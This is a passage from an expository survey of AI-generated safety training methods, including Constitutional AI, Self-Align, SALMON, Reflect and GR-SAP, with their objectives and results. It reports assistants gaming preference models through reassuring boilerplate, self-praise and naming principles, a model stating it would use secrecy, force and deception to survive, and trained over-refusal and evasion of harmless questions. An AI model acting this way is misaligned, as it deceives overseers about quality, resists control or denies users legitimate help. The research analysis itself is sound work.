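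The researchers also tried chain of thought, in which the helpful-only model takes over as the feedback model and reasons step by step before choosing. By the end of its reasoning it has usually named the better answer, so the probability of that letter is close to 1 and the label is effectively hard again. Assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme answers, so the researchers clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A label of 0.98 becomes 0.60, and the score gap it implies between the two answers shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.4. The clamp keeps the same answer preferred but discards most of the information about the margin, which was unreliable anyway. A looser clamp, at 20% to 80%, helped less.

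The preference model trains on these AI judgements of harmlessness together with human judgements of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then starts from the first-stage model and proceeds as in RLHF.

| Data | Who wrote or judged it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts, which try to draw out harmful answers | Crowdworkers | 42,496 |
| More red-team prompts | A pretrained model | 140,335 |
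| Comparisons for harmlessness, one per red-team prompt | The feedback model | 182,831 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | Crowdworkers | 135,296 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | A language model | 965,442 |

The paper's abstract describes the list of principles as the only human oversight, which is true only of harmlessness. People also made every helpfulness comparison, wrote nearly a quarter of the 182,831 red-team prompts and supplied the worked examples, and the helpful-only model was trained with RLHF. The generated red-team prompts imitate the human ones, so a kind of attack that no crowdworker thought of is unlikely to appear in the training data.

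### Results

The method depends on a model's ability to recognise the better of two answers. Bai and colleagues tested this on 438 pairs of answers that they had ranked themselves. About half of the pairs were new, and most of these concerned subtle harms. When it used chain-of-thought reasoning, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, came close to the accuracy of a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

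The main results come from crowdworkers who chatted with two models at once and chose the better answer at each turn. The researchers computed Elo scores from 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots of models in training. After the first stage, the 52-billion-parameter assistant was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than the RLHF assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless, and it was less helpful than either. The second stage made it clearly more harmless than both, with little loss of helpfulness. Chain-of-thought reasoning made it slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

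Experiments suggest that some parts of the method contribute little. To measure the effect of repeated revision, the researchers scored successive drafts with preference models trained on human labels. Harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions, and helpfulness scores fell. When the researchers read the drafts, however, they found that the first revision had usually removed most of the harm and later ones made only minor improvements. They warn that the scores become less reliable at higher values, where the later revisions lie.

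The criticism step helped small models. Large models revised almost as well without it, and the 52-billion-parameter model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. Bai and colleagues kept the step partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That seems optimistic, because if a model writes much the same revision with no criticism or with a mistaken one, a reader can learn little from the criticism about why the answer changed.

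Using more principles did not significantly affect how harmless the revisions were. The researchers expected a longer list to produce more varied answers for reinforcement learning to select from, but they did not measure variety. The 16 principles all concern harm, often in nearly the same words, so the result doesn't show that the content of a constitution is unimportant.

With too much reinforcement learning, the assistant became harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or added reassuring boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to red-team prompts. In one sample, a user asks whether white people are superior, and the assistant replies that the idea is false and harmful, then that the user is valued exactly as they are. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. The preference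 model evidently rewarded such phrases, so its score could not have exposed the problem, and people had to read the answers to find it. Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive answers seemed to help.

### Was it better than RLHF?

In a memo on the method, Anthropic (2023) called the result a "Pareto improvement" over RLHF, meaning that the new assistant was both more helpful and more harmless. The crowdworkers' choices suggest the same, but the comparison gave Constitutional AI an advantage.

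When two answers were equally harmless, the raters were instructed to prefer the one that engaged with the question over the evasive one. The RLHF assistant had learned from older comparisons, in which workers had chosen the more harmless answer and had often rewarded evasion. It was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it was trained on, while the principles for the new assistant discouraged some of the habits that raters would dislike. The RLHF assistant's harmlessness score fell late in training, probably because the assistant was becoming more evasive. Bai and colleagues explain all of this and also note that the raters came from a different company than the workers who had labelled the older data.

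For their other measure of harm, a model predicted, on a scale from 0 to 4, how successfully a hostile user had gotten harmful content out of the assistant. This score did not involve a preference for engagement, and it showed the RLHF assistant and the constitutional ones all becoming steadily less harmful during training. Some of the Elo advantage may therefore reflect how the assistants declined requests rather than how often they did harm.

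A fair test would have required collecting new human comparisons under the new instructions and training an RLHF assistant on them. Without that test, the experiment can't show that AI labels are better than human labels for the same goal. It does show that a developer can change the goal by editing a few sentences. The change benefited users, since the constitutional assistant answered the career question at length and almost never gave an evasive reply.

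### Does the gain come from a stronger critic?

Many developers outside Anthropic adopted a different form of AI feedback, with a strong commercial model judging the answers of a weaker one. They typically fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether the feedback itself caused the gains.

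For the second step, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate preference model. DPO scores an answer as β · log(p_new/p_old), where p_old and p_new are the assistant's probabilities of giving that answer before and during training, and β is a constant. Putting these scores into the usual preference formula lets the assistant learn directly from the comparisons.

The AlpacaEval benchmark uses a judge model to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Feedback from GPT-4 raised most models' win rates on it by more than 10 percentage points, but fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4 did as well or better. After that fine-tuning, GPT-4's feedback added little or nothing, even though GPT-4 was also the judge in the test, which should have favoured feedback.

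Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation of 100 possible answers. A weak student model usually picks answers near the 40th percentile in quality, and a teacher model picks answers near the 80th. Training the student on ranked pairs of its own answers improves it, but hardly any of the pairs contain an answer as good as the teacher's, so training it to copy the teacher works better. This also helps explain the first stage of Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues included so that the model would already produce reasonable answers when the ranking began.

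These results don't apply directly to the original method. AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows instructions, not whether it is harmless, and Bai and colleagues used Anthropic's own models in every role. Their second stage clearly improved on the first, so the warning applies more to replications that use a stronger model from another developer as the critic.

### A replication with a small model

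*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the procedure with Meta's Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as the largest model in the original experiments. Llama criticised and revised its own answers to produce 10,000 training examples. For the second stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged pairs of answers, and Zhang used 5,000 of these comparisons to train Llama with DPO.

The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, fell from 71% to 42%. The score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Almost all of that loss came in the second turn, where the average dropped by a full point. Some answers also ended by wishing the user a great day in a loop. Zhang traced this to the training data, in which many of Llama's revisions contained rows of repeated emojis. The model had learned to repeat whole sentences as well.

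Zhang concludes that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models. The experiment is too small to establish this, since it tested only one size of model and its most visible failure came from material that a simple clean-up might have removed. But it is good evidence that a model that writes its own training data can turn a minor flaw in its writing into a serious one, and that a developer who checks only the attack success rate will miss it.

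An example from the study suggests another problem with the data. A user asks which bank robbers were the most effective and got away with it, and Llama begins a list with John Dillinger. The criticism is that the question has an admiring tone, though nothing in the answer is offensive. The revision is a lecture on the seriousness of crime. In the second stage, GPT-4o chooses between two answers using a principle about toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias. One is a refusal on the grounds that the subject would need too much research, and the other is a warning against robbery. GPT-4o picks the refusal, so the assistant trains on a false excuse for not answering a harmless question about history. HEx-PHI cannot detect the resulting over-refusal because all its requests should be refused.

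### One score for many principles

The original method trains a single preference model on judgements made under 16 principles. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) instead trains a separate preference model for each of 12 narrower qualities, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The simplest way to combine their scores is a weighted sum, w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₁₂R₁₂, where each R is one model's score.

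Crowdworkers strongly preferred the resulting Llama-2-7B assistant to one trained with a single preference model, for which Williams had copied Anthropic's principles and prompt. Separate models also beat a control with 12 preference models all trained on the original mixture, so the benefit did not come merely from averaging more models. Adding the scores, taking the lowest or using the median gave similar results.

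When Williams fitted the weights to human preferences, sycophancy was the only quality with a negative weight, because people had tended to prefer the more flattering answers. A single preference model would have hidden this preference. With separate scores, a developer can notice it and change the weight without collecting the feedback again.

### One broad principle or many narrow ones

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could work out good behaviour from roughly one idea, doing what is best for humanity. The researchers focused on traits that ordinary harmlessness training can miss. When they asked a helpful-only model how it would protect something essential to its survival, it suggested secrecy, force and deception. They stress that they measured what models say, and do not claim that models have desires.

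They wrote one constitution against five such traits: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, risk-seeking, and a model's insistence on having its own identity. The other constitution mentioned only the good of humanity. They used each to train preference models of up to 175 billion parameters and tested whether the models scored a harmless answer above a risky one on nine sets of questions. The largest good-for-humanity model did nearly as well as the specialised one on several traits. On self-identity, it chose correctly only about 60% of the time, perhaps because the trait has no obvious connection with human welfare. At 52 billion parameters and below, the broad constitution did not work well for these traits.

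The largest good-for-humanity model did surprisingly well at judging ordinary harm. Kundu and colleagues tested it on 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful one. It picked that answer more often than a preference model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

However, the broad constitution was less general than "one principle" suggests. It consisted of nine questions, including which answer puts humanity's good above the AI's own interests, which nearly describes the traits in the test. The 97,706 training prompts were also developed from 44 questions about the same five traits. The experiment shows that a broad instruction can work when the training prompts already focus on the relevant problems, but it does not show how the instruction would perform on problems nobody had anticipated.

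Assistants trained by reinforcement learning on the good-for-humanity scores expressed much less interest in power or survival. They also answered "No" to almost any question about whether they would make a given statement, including one in favour of welcoming immigrants. Some of the improvement therefore came from a general tendency to disclaim opinions.

One version, whose preference model used no helpfulness data, became evasive after about 250 training steps. Crowdworkers, who were again told to penalise evasion, eventually rated it lower for harmlessness, but on the 0-to-4 scale of harm it was the most harmless of the three assistants in the experiment. The two measures ranked the same assistants in different orders, which supports the suspicion about the comparison with RLHF.

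Broad principles also leave more of the moral judgement to the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that a model will interpret a phrase such as "good for humanity" through its training data, and so may favour the perspectives best represented there. Developers may find this hard to detect before they release the model. Kundu and colleagues see a use for both broad and specific principles, since specific ones still gave finer control over particular harms.

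A specific constitution doesn't have to be long. *C3AI* (2025) started with 58 principles and chose the 15 most informative, using a statistical method that groups related items. Those 15 still made an effective constitution.

### Principles from the public

Anthropic researchers had written or chosen the principles in all the early experiments. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead asked 1,002 US adults, a sample balanced by age, gender, income and geography, how an AI chatbot should behave. Participants voted on one another's statements on Polis, an online platform for public consultation, and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or unsuitable entries.

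Polis divided the voters into two groups based on their patterns of opinion. The researchers ranked each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A statement that either group mostly rejects scores low, however large the other group is. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution for its Claude assistants (a predecessor of the much longer one from 2026). The cut-off was a score of 0.723.

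The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public one put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each and kept everything else the same, including the human helpfulness data, the prompts and the random seeds. This makes the comparison an unusually well-controlled test of how a constitution's content affects a model.

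The public model scored lower for bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The two models did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and crowdworkers found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the standard model led by 22 Elo points, a barely significant difference that predicts it would win about 53% of comparisons. It is slightly uncertain which model did better, because the paper labels this score harmlessness in its text and harmfulness in its table. Individual answers differed more. For example, the public model explained why the moon landing was real, while the standard model refused to discuss whether it had been faked.

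The training prompts may have limited the effect of the new principles. A principle about disabled users can influence a label only if the two answers to a prompt differ in how well they serve those users. Huang and colleagues used the same red-team prompts for both models and acknowledge that prompts suited to the public constitution might have been better. They also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

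A public vote requires people to put their values into words. Inverse Constitutional AI instead has a language model infer principles from people's choices between answers. But a choice can have several explanations. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase the concern in English. The other is longer and asks what the two words mean. A model might infer from the annotator's choice of the longer reply that people like detail, but the annotator had found the first reply a little snarky.

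Bell and colleagues therefore drew half of their principles from the reasons annotators had given for their choices, and half from a survey about the values an AI should follow. A language model rewrote the comments as principles, and a program grouped similar ones. The model then summarised each group, and the program selected ten principles in all. Of 51 survey participants, 41 preferred the resulting constitution for their own use over one made by the inverse method. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and showed no clear preference for either set, so the appeal seems to come from the principles in combination.

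The inverse method yields many principles about style but few about safety, and reasons alone would not fix this. Annotators mostly compare answers from assistants that already behave well, in conversations where danger seldom comes up. Bell and colleagues therefore added the survey. They then trained a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on each constitution and gave both versions 100 red-team prompts. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of answers from the model with inferred principles and 11% of answers from the other. The researchers classified the answers themselves and trained only one model per constitution, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The two models scored almost the same on BBQ and a test of general knowledge.

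## Self-Align and SALMON, 2023: principles applied while the answer is written

Constitutional AI applies its principles to finished answers, which must come from an assistant already trained on human feedback. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to do without that assistant in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. Their method, Self-Align, puts the principles in the prompt so that a pretrained model can follow them as it writes. They applied it to LLaMA-65B, the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, and called the resulting assistant Dromedary.

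### The four steps of Self-Align

First, the model writes its own prompts. A program shows it some of 175 hand-written tasks, has it invent similar ones, discards poor or repetitive results and adds the rest to the pool. This existing technique, called Self-Instruct, yielded 267,597 prompts. To widen coverage, Sun and colleagues wrote 20 more seed prompts, each naming a type of question that a static model cannot answer or is likely to get wrong, such as questions about future events or the law. For each type, the model proposed topics, such as water, and wrote questions of that type about them, which added 99,121 prompts. The researchers call this red-teaming, but as they define it, it tests the limits of a model's knowledge and is milder than the hostile prompts in Constitutional AI.

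Second, the model answers each prompt after reading 16 principles and five worked examples, which total about 1,800 tokens. One principle is to discourage illegal, immoral or harmful activities. Many of the others are about answering well, such as by reasoning step by step or admitting ignorance.

Each worked example has a passage of "internal thoughts" between the question and the answer. In one, a user asks who the US president is in 2025. In its internal thoughts, the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and picks out rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge). It then answers that it cannot predict the president in 2025, names Joe Biden as president in 2021 and suggests checking a current source. The model imitates this pattern for the new prompts. After the researchers filtered out low-quality answers, 258,878 prompt-answer pairs remained.

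Third, the researchers deleted the principles, worked examples and internal thoughts, and fine-tuned the original LLaMA model on the prompts and answers alone. This makes the model follow the principles without seeing them. The answers came from the distribution p(answer | principles, examples, prompt), but fine-tuning maximises log p(answer | prompt). Suppose the model admits ignorance on 90% of questions about the future when its prompt contains the principles, and on 20% when it does not. In the training data, 90% of the answers to such questions then admit ignorance, and the model can predict them well only by raising its rate without the principles from 20% towards 90%. If the training text had kept the principles, the model would already have given these answers a high probability, so training would have changed little.

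Removing the principles also frees 1,800 tokens for conversation. Sun and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model did better on alignment benchmarks than the original model with the principles in its prompt. But the fine-tuned model also learns any mistakes the original made in applying the rules, and the training text no longer shows which rule the model applied. OpenAI's later deliberative alignment also removes the rules but keeps the reasoning.

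The fine-tuned model often answered too briefly or recited encyclopedia passages without addressing the question. To correct this side effect in the fourth step, the researchers prompted the model to be more talkative, collected 358,777 longer answers and fine-tuned the original model on those, again leaving out the prompt.

Sun and colleagues say humans contributed fewer than 300 lines of text. That count excludes 910 short examples that were adapted from another project and used to train Dromedary to identify itself.

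### What Dromedary's scores measure

The main safety result comes from a multiple-choice test, HHH Eval, in which a model picks the better of two ready-made answers. The table gives the share of correct choices. Alpaca is a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model.

| Category | LLaMA-65B | Alpaca-65B | Dromedary before step four | Final Dromedary | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
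| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Honest | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Each category has only about 50 pairs, so the rise from 0.71 to 0.91 on harmlessness amounts to about ten pairs. Sun and colleagues call the overall drop from 0.85 to 0.83 after the last step a "verbose tax". It amounts to about four pairs, nearly all in the "other" category.

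A more serious problem is that recognising a harmless answer is easier than writing one. In *SALMON*, their next study, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave the same test to LLaMA-2-70B, a newer pretrained model with no assistant training, and it also scored 0.91 on harmlessness. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse a harmful request.

When asked how to get into someone else's online accounts, Dromedary declines and explains that this is illegal. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", it replies that it cannot give a definitive answer, then lists poll results, including the share of Americans who would not vote for an Asian-American president. Dromedary treats the question as open and offers other people's prejudice as evidence, though its reply contains no hateful words. An OpenAI model given the same question advised judging each person individually.

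These are selected samples, and Sun and colleagues did not count how often hostile prompts succeeded. They left human evaluation to future work, along with ablations that would add or remove principles to measure the effect of each, so it is unclear whether the ethics principle had much effect or whether the five worked examples would have been enough on their own.

### SALMON: a preference model that reads the principles

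SALMON's preference model takes a list of principles as input along with each answer, so a developer can change what it rewards by editing the list. Constitutional AI's preference model doesn't take the principles as input, so a developer who changes one has to relabel the pairs and retrain the model.

To make the training data, an assistant built with an improved version of Self-Align wrote two answers to each of about 9,800 prompts. It then compared each pair under ten principles, one at a time. The score for each principle was the difference between the log-probabilities of choosing answer A and answer B, averaged over both orders of presentation because models often favour one position. For each pair, a program drew some of the principles at random and reversed a few of them, for example changing an instruction to avoid offensive content into one to produce it. The label came from the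 principle with the widest gap between the answers.

In the paper's example, answer A scores 2 for concise, 3 for ethical and 6 for specific, while B scores 1, 5 and 5. The program has reversed the ethical principle, so B's two-point lead there becomes a two-point lead for A. A leads by only one point on each of the other two principles, so the ethical principle decides the label, which is A. Without the reversal, the label would have been B. The preference model needs the list of principles to predict such labels, because the answers alone don't determine the winner. The rule is crude, though, because a single principle decides each label even when the others favor the other answer.

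The training loss is the usual one for preference models, with the list of principles P as an extra input:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁, P) − r(x, y₂, P))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred answer, y₂ the other answer, r the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). During reinforcement learning, the program draws three of 14 principles for each prompt. Training then maximises r(x, y, P) − β · KL, where β is 0.02 and KL measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

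The resulting assistant, Dromedary-2, is based on LLaMA-2-70B. Reinforcement learning raised its MT-Bench score from 6.91 to 7.37, compared with 6.88 for Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which was trained on more than 1.4 million human comparisons. On AlpacaEval, Meta's model did better, with a win rate of 92.7% against 88.3% for Dromedary-2. Sun and colleagues had also added a bonus for longer answers, because users and trained assistants tend to prefer them. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, so some of the improvement may reflect length.

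Sun and colleagues describe Dromedary-2 as using six human demonstrations and no human preference labels. However, they first trained its preference model on 320,000 comparisons from public datasets, half of them human judgements collected by Anthropic. Anthropic's judgements probably mattered a good deal for safety. After this first stage, the preference model picked the less harmful answer in 70.3% of Anthropic's test pairs. Synthetic training raised this only to 71.2%, with safety principles in the input. The assistant that supplied the synthetic labels picked the less harmful answer in 54.3% of pairs when asked directly, little better than guessing.

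The synthetic data did add control. When helpfulness principles replaced safety ones, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 72.1% on pairs that test helpfulness and fell from 71.2% to 64.1% on pairs that test harmlessness.

Synthetic training also seems to have introduced a fault. The researchers noticed that the assistant had begun to praise its own answers, which raised its scores. To measure the effect, they added a sentence of self-praise to the helpfulness test, apparently to the worse answer in each pair. The preference model's accuracy on this version was 56.3% before synthetic training and 17.3% after, although its accuracy on the ordinary test barely changed (71.8% and 72.1%). Once the researchers knew about the self-praise, they corrected for it by adding a principle against commenting on one's own response, which raised accuracy on the altered test to 89.8% without any new comparisons.

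New principles had less effect on the assistants themselves. Sun and colleagues trained the base LLaMA-2-70B model for a few dozen steps with 11 principles about harm, and its harmlessness score on HHH Eval rose from 0.91 to 0.93, a gain of about one question. They suggest that the training prompts, which came from ordinary conversations, may have offered too few chances to apply these principles. They also tried to make Llama 2 chat refuse less often by training it with principles about helpfulness only. Its MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 6.88 to 6.95, but they did not count refusals.

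### Reflect: checking at run time and saving the results

By 2026, models could follow long instructions well enough to check their own answers against a whole constitution while a user waited. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without any training. The model answers with the constitution in its prompt, then rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, it writes a critique and a revised answer. The revised answer goes directly to the user, whereas Constitutional AI used its revised answers as training data.

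The researchers tested three models on 500 prompts from each of two red-teaming datasets, with a separate constitution for each dataset. A larger model, GPT-4.1, rated the answers against each principle, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. The table compares the first answers with the final ones.

| Model | 12-principle constitution: before → after | 10-principle constitution: before → after |
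|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7% → 3.5% | 10.4% → 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% → 13.3% | 16.9% → 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.0% → 2.9% | 13.8% → 7.7% |

The judge agreed with human raters about violations roughly as often as the raters agreed with each other. But few of these violations have much to do with safety, because Bell and colleagues deliberately chose principles that the models had not been trained on, such as gentle humour, poetic framing and references to US history. In one sample, a user asks how to cause psychological harm through online trolling. The model declines in its first answer and suggests support for victims, but then gives that answer 1 out of 5 for humour. The revision adds a joke comparing a troll to a dinner guest who juggles knives. With a plain constitution of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, GPT-4.1-mini's violation rate was 0.27% before revision and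 0.20% after it, so the experiment could have shown only a small safety benefit.

Reflect used five times as many tokens as a single answer with the 12-principle constitution. Training a model on the revised answers can avoid this extra token use. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 revised answers to prompts from real chatbot conversations. As in Self-Align, they left the constitution out of the training text, but only in half of the examples. Without the constitution in its prompt, the model's average rating rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. The low starting rating is unsurprising, since the model had not been told to be poetic or funny. Training by DPO on pairs of original and revised answers reached only 1.70, but the researchers used a learning-rate setting a twentieth as high, so this is not a fair comparison of the two methods.

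The fine-tuned models sometimes gave worse results when the researchers ran them inside Reflect. Bell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to mention the principles by name, which let poor answers pass the self-check. They also think the GPT-4.1 judge favours answers that list the principles, so the score of 4.60 may be inflated.

### GR-SAP: regenerating a model's safety data

Later fine-tuning can weaken safety training, even when the new data is harmless, such as school mathematics. Mixing some of the original safety data into the new training set helps, but developers rarely publish that data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had the model regenerate it. They told the model that it had once refused a request on a sensitive subject and asked it to repeat the request. They also supplied the first words of the reply, so the model would continue directly with the request.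 They did this 512 times for each of 38 subjects, then had the model answer these requests.

A program removes odd, duplicate and irrelevant requests, and the safety classifier WildGuard flags unsafe answers, usually fewer than 10%. For each flagged answer, the program prompts the model with a note that the request is harmful and should be refused, then replaces the old answer with the new refusal. The regenerated examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

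Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. The table gives the average share of harmful answers to four sets of test prompts. AEGIS and BeaverTails are public safety datasets, from which the researchers had removed answers labelled unsafe.

| Model | No safety data | AEGIS | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
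| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

GR-SAP did best on three of the four models and slightly worse than AEGIS on Mistral. Accuracy on the new tasks mostly changed by less than a percentage point, but Mistral lost about nine points on one language task and four on medical questions. Only OLMo 2's original safety data is public, and mixing it in gave 0.60%, about the same as GR-SAP.

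Fang and colleagues argue that the regenerated data can reliably stand in for the original. They show that the distance between the two datasets equals the distance between their requests plus the average distance between their answers, and argue that both are small. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, OLMo 2's regenerated data scored 0.46 for requests and 0.65 for answers, while the public datasets averaged 0.29 and 0.24. The regenerated data is therefore closer to the original than the public datasets are, but far from identical to it.

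For Llama 3, most of the reduction in harmful answers came from replacing unsafe regenerated answers with refusals. Mixing in its regenerated answers unchanged gave 5.91% harmful answers, barely better than using no safety data. Filtering the requests and dropping the unsafe answers gave 4.99%, while replacing those answers with refusals gave 0.58%. That is also lower than the original model's rate of 3.73% before any fine-tuning.

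WildGuard selected the answers to replace and also scored the final tests, so its errors affect both the training data and the test results. Fang and colleagues rescored the original models, but not the fine-tuned ones, with another classifier, Llama Guard 3. The two classifiers showed similar trends across the original models, but the shares of answers they flagged could differ widely. On one set of prompts, WildGuard flagged 31% of Mistral's answers and Llama Guard 3 flagged 9%.

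They also did not test for over-refusal. One of their examples of an unsafe answer is Llama 3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. A model trained with GR-SAP would learn to refuse this request, and its harmfulness score would improve.

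## What the three designs optimise for

By the end of 2023, ToxiGen, Constitutional AI and Self-Align had given developers three ways to use generated text for safety training. Each method trains a model to raise or lower one number, called the objective. Training directly improves only that number, so whether the model becomes safer depends on how closely the number tracks safety.

### The objectives in plain notation

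A classifier trained on ToxiGen reads a sentence x and outputs p(x), the probability that it is toxic. The prompt label y is 1 if the prompt was toxic and 0 if it was benign. The standard loss for such a classifier, averaged over all sentences, is

loss = −[y · log p(x) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p(x))]

Only one of the two terms applies to each sentence. If the label is 1, the loss is −log p(x), which approaches zero as the classifier becomes certain that the sentence is toxic. The formula contains only the prompt labels, which Hartvigsen and colleagues call proxies for the true ones. A classifier that identified with certainty which kind of prompt GPT-3 was given would reach a loss of zero, but its labels would still differ from human readers' labels on roughly a quarter of the sentences.

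Constitutional AI has two objectives, one after the other. The first stage maximises the average of

log p(revised answer | request)

The second stage has no target answer. The assistant writes its own answer y to a request x, the preference model gives it a score r(x, y), and training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ · KL

*SALMON* also uses KL to measure drift from the starting model. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, programs often estimate KL token by token, from the difference between the new and old log probabilities, while the score is usually given once, at the end of the answer.

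The penalty is meant to stop the assistant from drifting towards text that the preference model misjudges, but Anthropic's was very weak. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used a λ of 0.001. KL typically stayed below 100, so the penalty came to less than 0.1 points. A lead of 0.1 points predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer only 52% of the time. The researchers suspected the penalty was unnecessary, and Constitutional AI reused their settings.

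Self-Align maximises the average of

log p(answer | prompt), with answers drawn from p_base(answer | principles, examples, prompt)

The principle-driven objective resembles the first stage of Constitutional AI, but it uses uncorrected answers straight from the pretrained model, p_base, with the principles in its prompt. On average, no model can give these answers a higher log probability than the prompted model that generated them. The objective therefore trains the model to copy how p_base behaves when prompted with the principles, except for the low-quality answers that a filter removed.

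### One subject in each pipeline

The following example is invented, but its steps follow the published procedures. The subject is a colleague who uses a wheelchair and may have to travel for work.

For ToxiGen, a program draws five benign demonstrations about people with physical disabilities, and GPT-3 adds the sentence "people who use wheelchairs travel for work all the time". The record contains the prompt, the sentence, the decoding method, the group and the prompt label, 0. The label is 0 because the demonstrations are benign, and it is set before GPT-3 generates the sentence. A classifier trained on this record learns to treat such remarks as harmless.

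GPT-3 could have written the same sentence after five toxic demonstrations, and the label would then be 1. If the classifier gives the sentence a 10% probability of being toxic, the loss is 0.11 with the correct label and 2.30 with the wrong one. The wrong label therefore changes the classifier much more than the correct one.

Constitutional AI starts with a request that invites a bad answer. For example, a manager asks whether to leave a new colleague off the travel list, and the helpful-only model agrees that this would be simpler. The model then criticises its answer using a principle about social bias, objecting that the manager would be deciding for her. Its revision advises the manager to ask her, as with anyone else, and to find out what arrangements would help. The request and this revision form the first training record. The model judges the revision to be an improvement by its own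 reading of the principle, and the assistant learns to give such advice in its first answer.

For the second record, the assistant writes two new answers. Answer A gives the same advice, while B adds an accusation of prejudice. The feedback model compares them using a principle about what a wise and friendly person would say, and gives A a probability of 0.8 of being the better answer. The record contains the request, both answers and that probability. The preference model learns to score A about 1.4 points above B, and the assistant learns to write answers that score highly.

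In Self-Align, the base model also writes the questions. Given the type "questions that require legal expertise" and the topic of business travel, it might write a question about whether an employer must pay for accessible transport. In its internal thoughts, it selects the rules on candour and clarification. It then writes that many countries require reasonable adjustments but the details vary, and adds a question about where the user works. Only the original question and the answer go into the training data, so the trained model learns to answer this way without seeing the rules. Because the base model checks its own answer against the rules, if it had wrongly stated that the law is the same everywhere, the trained model would learn that error.

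| | ToxiGen | Constitutional AI | Self-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product trained | Toxicity classifier | Chat assistant | Chat assistant |
| Source of inputs | Sentences by GPT-3 | Requests by crowdworkers and a pretrained model | Questions by the base model |
| Source of labels or target answers | The type of prompt | A model's revisions and rankings; human rankings for helpfulness | The base model, with principles in its prompt |
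| Human input | 26 sets of demonstrations; checks on about 9,750 sentences | 32 principles, worked examples, 42,496 red-team prompts, 135,296 helpfulness comparisons | 195 seed prompts, 16 principles, five worked examples |
| Quantity maximised | Log probability of the prompt label | Log probability of revised answers, then preference-model score minus a small penalty | Log probability of the principle-guided answers |
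| Likeliest failure | Learning the generator's style or a wrong label | Pleasing the preference model | Repeating the base model's mistakes |

### How each failure follows from its objective

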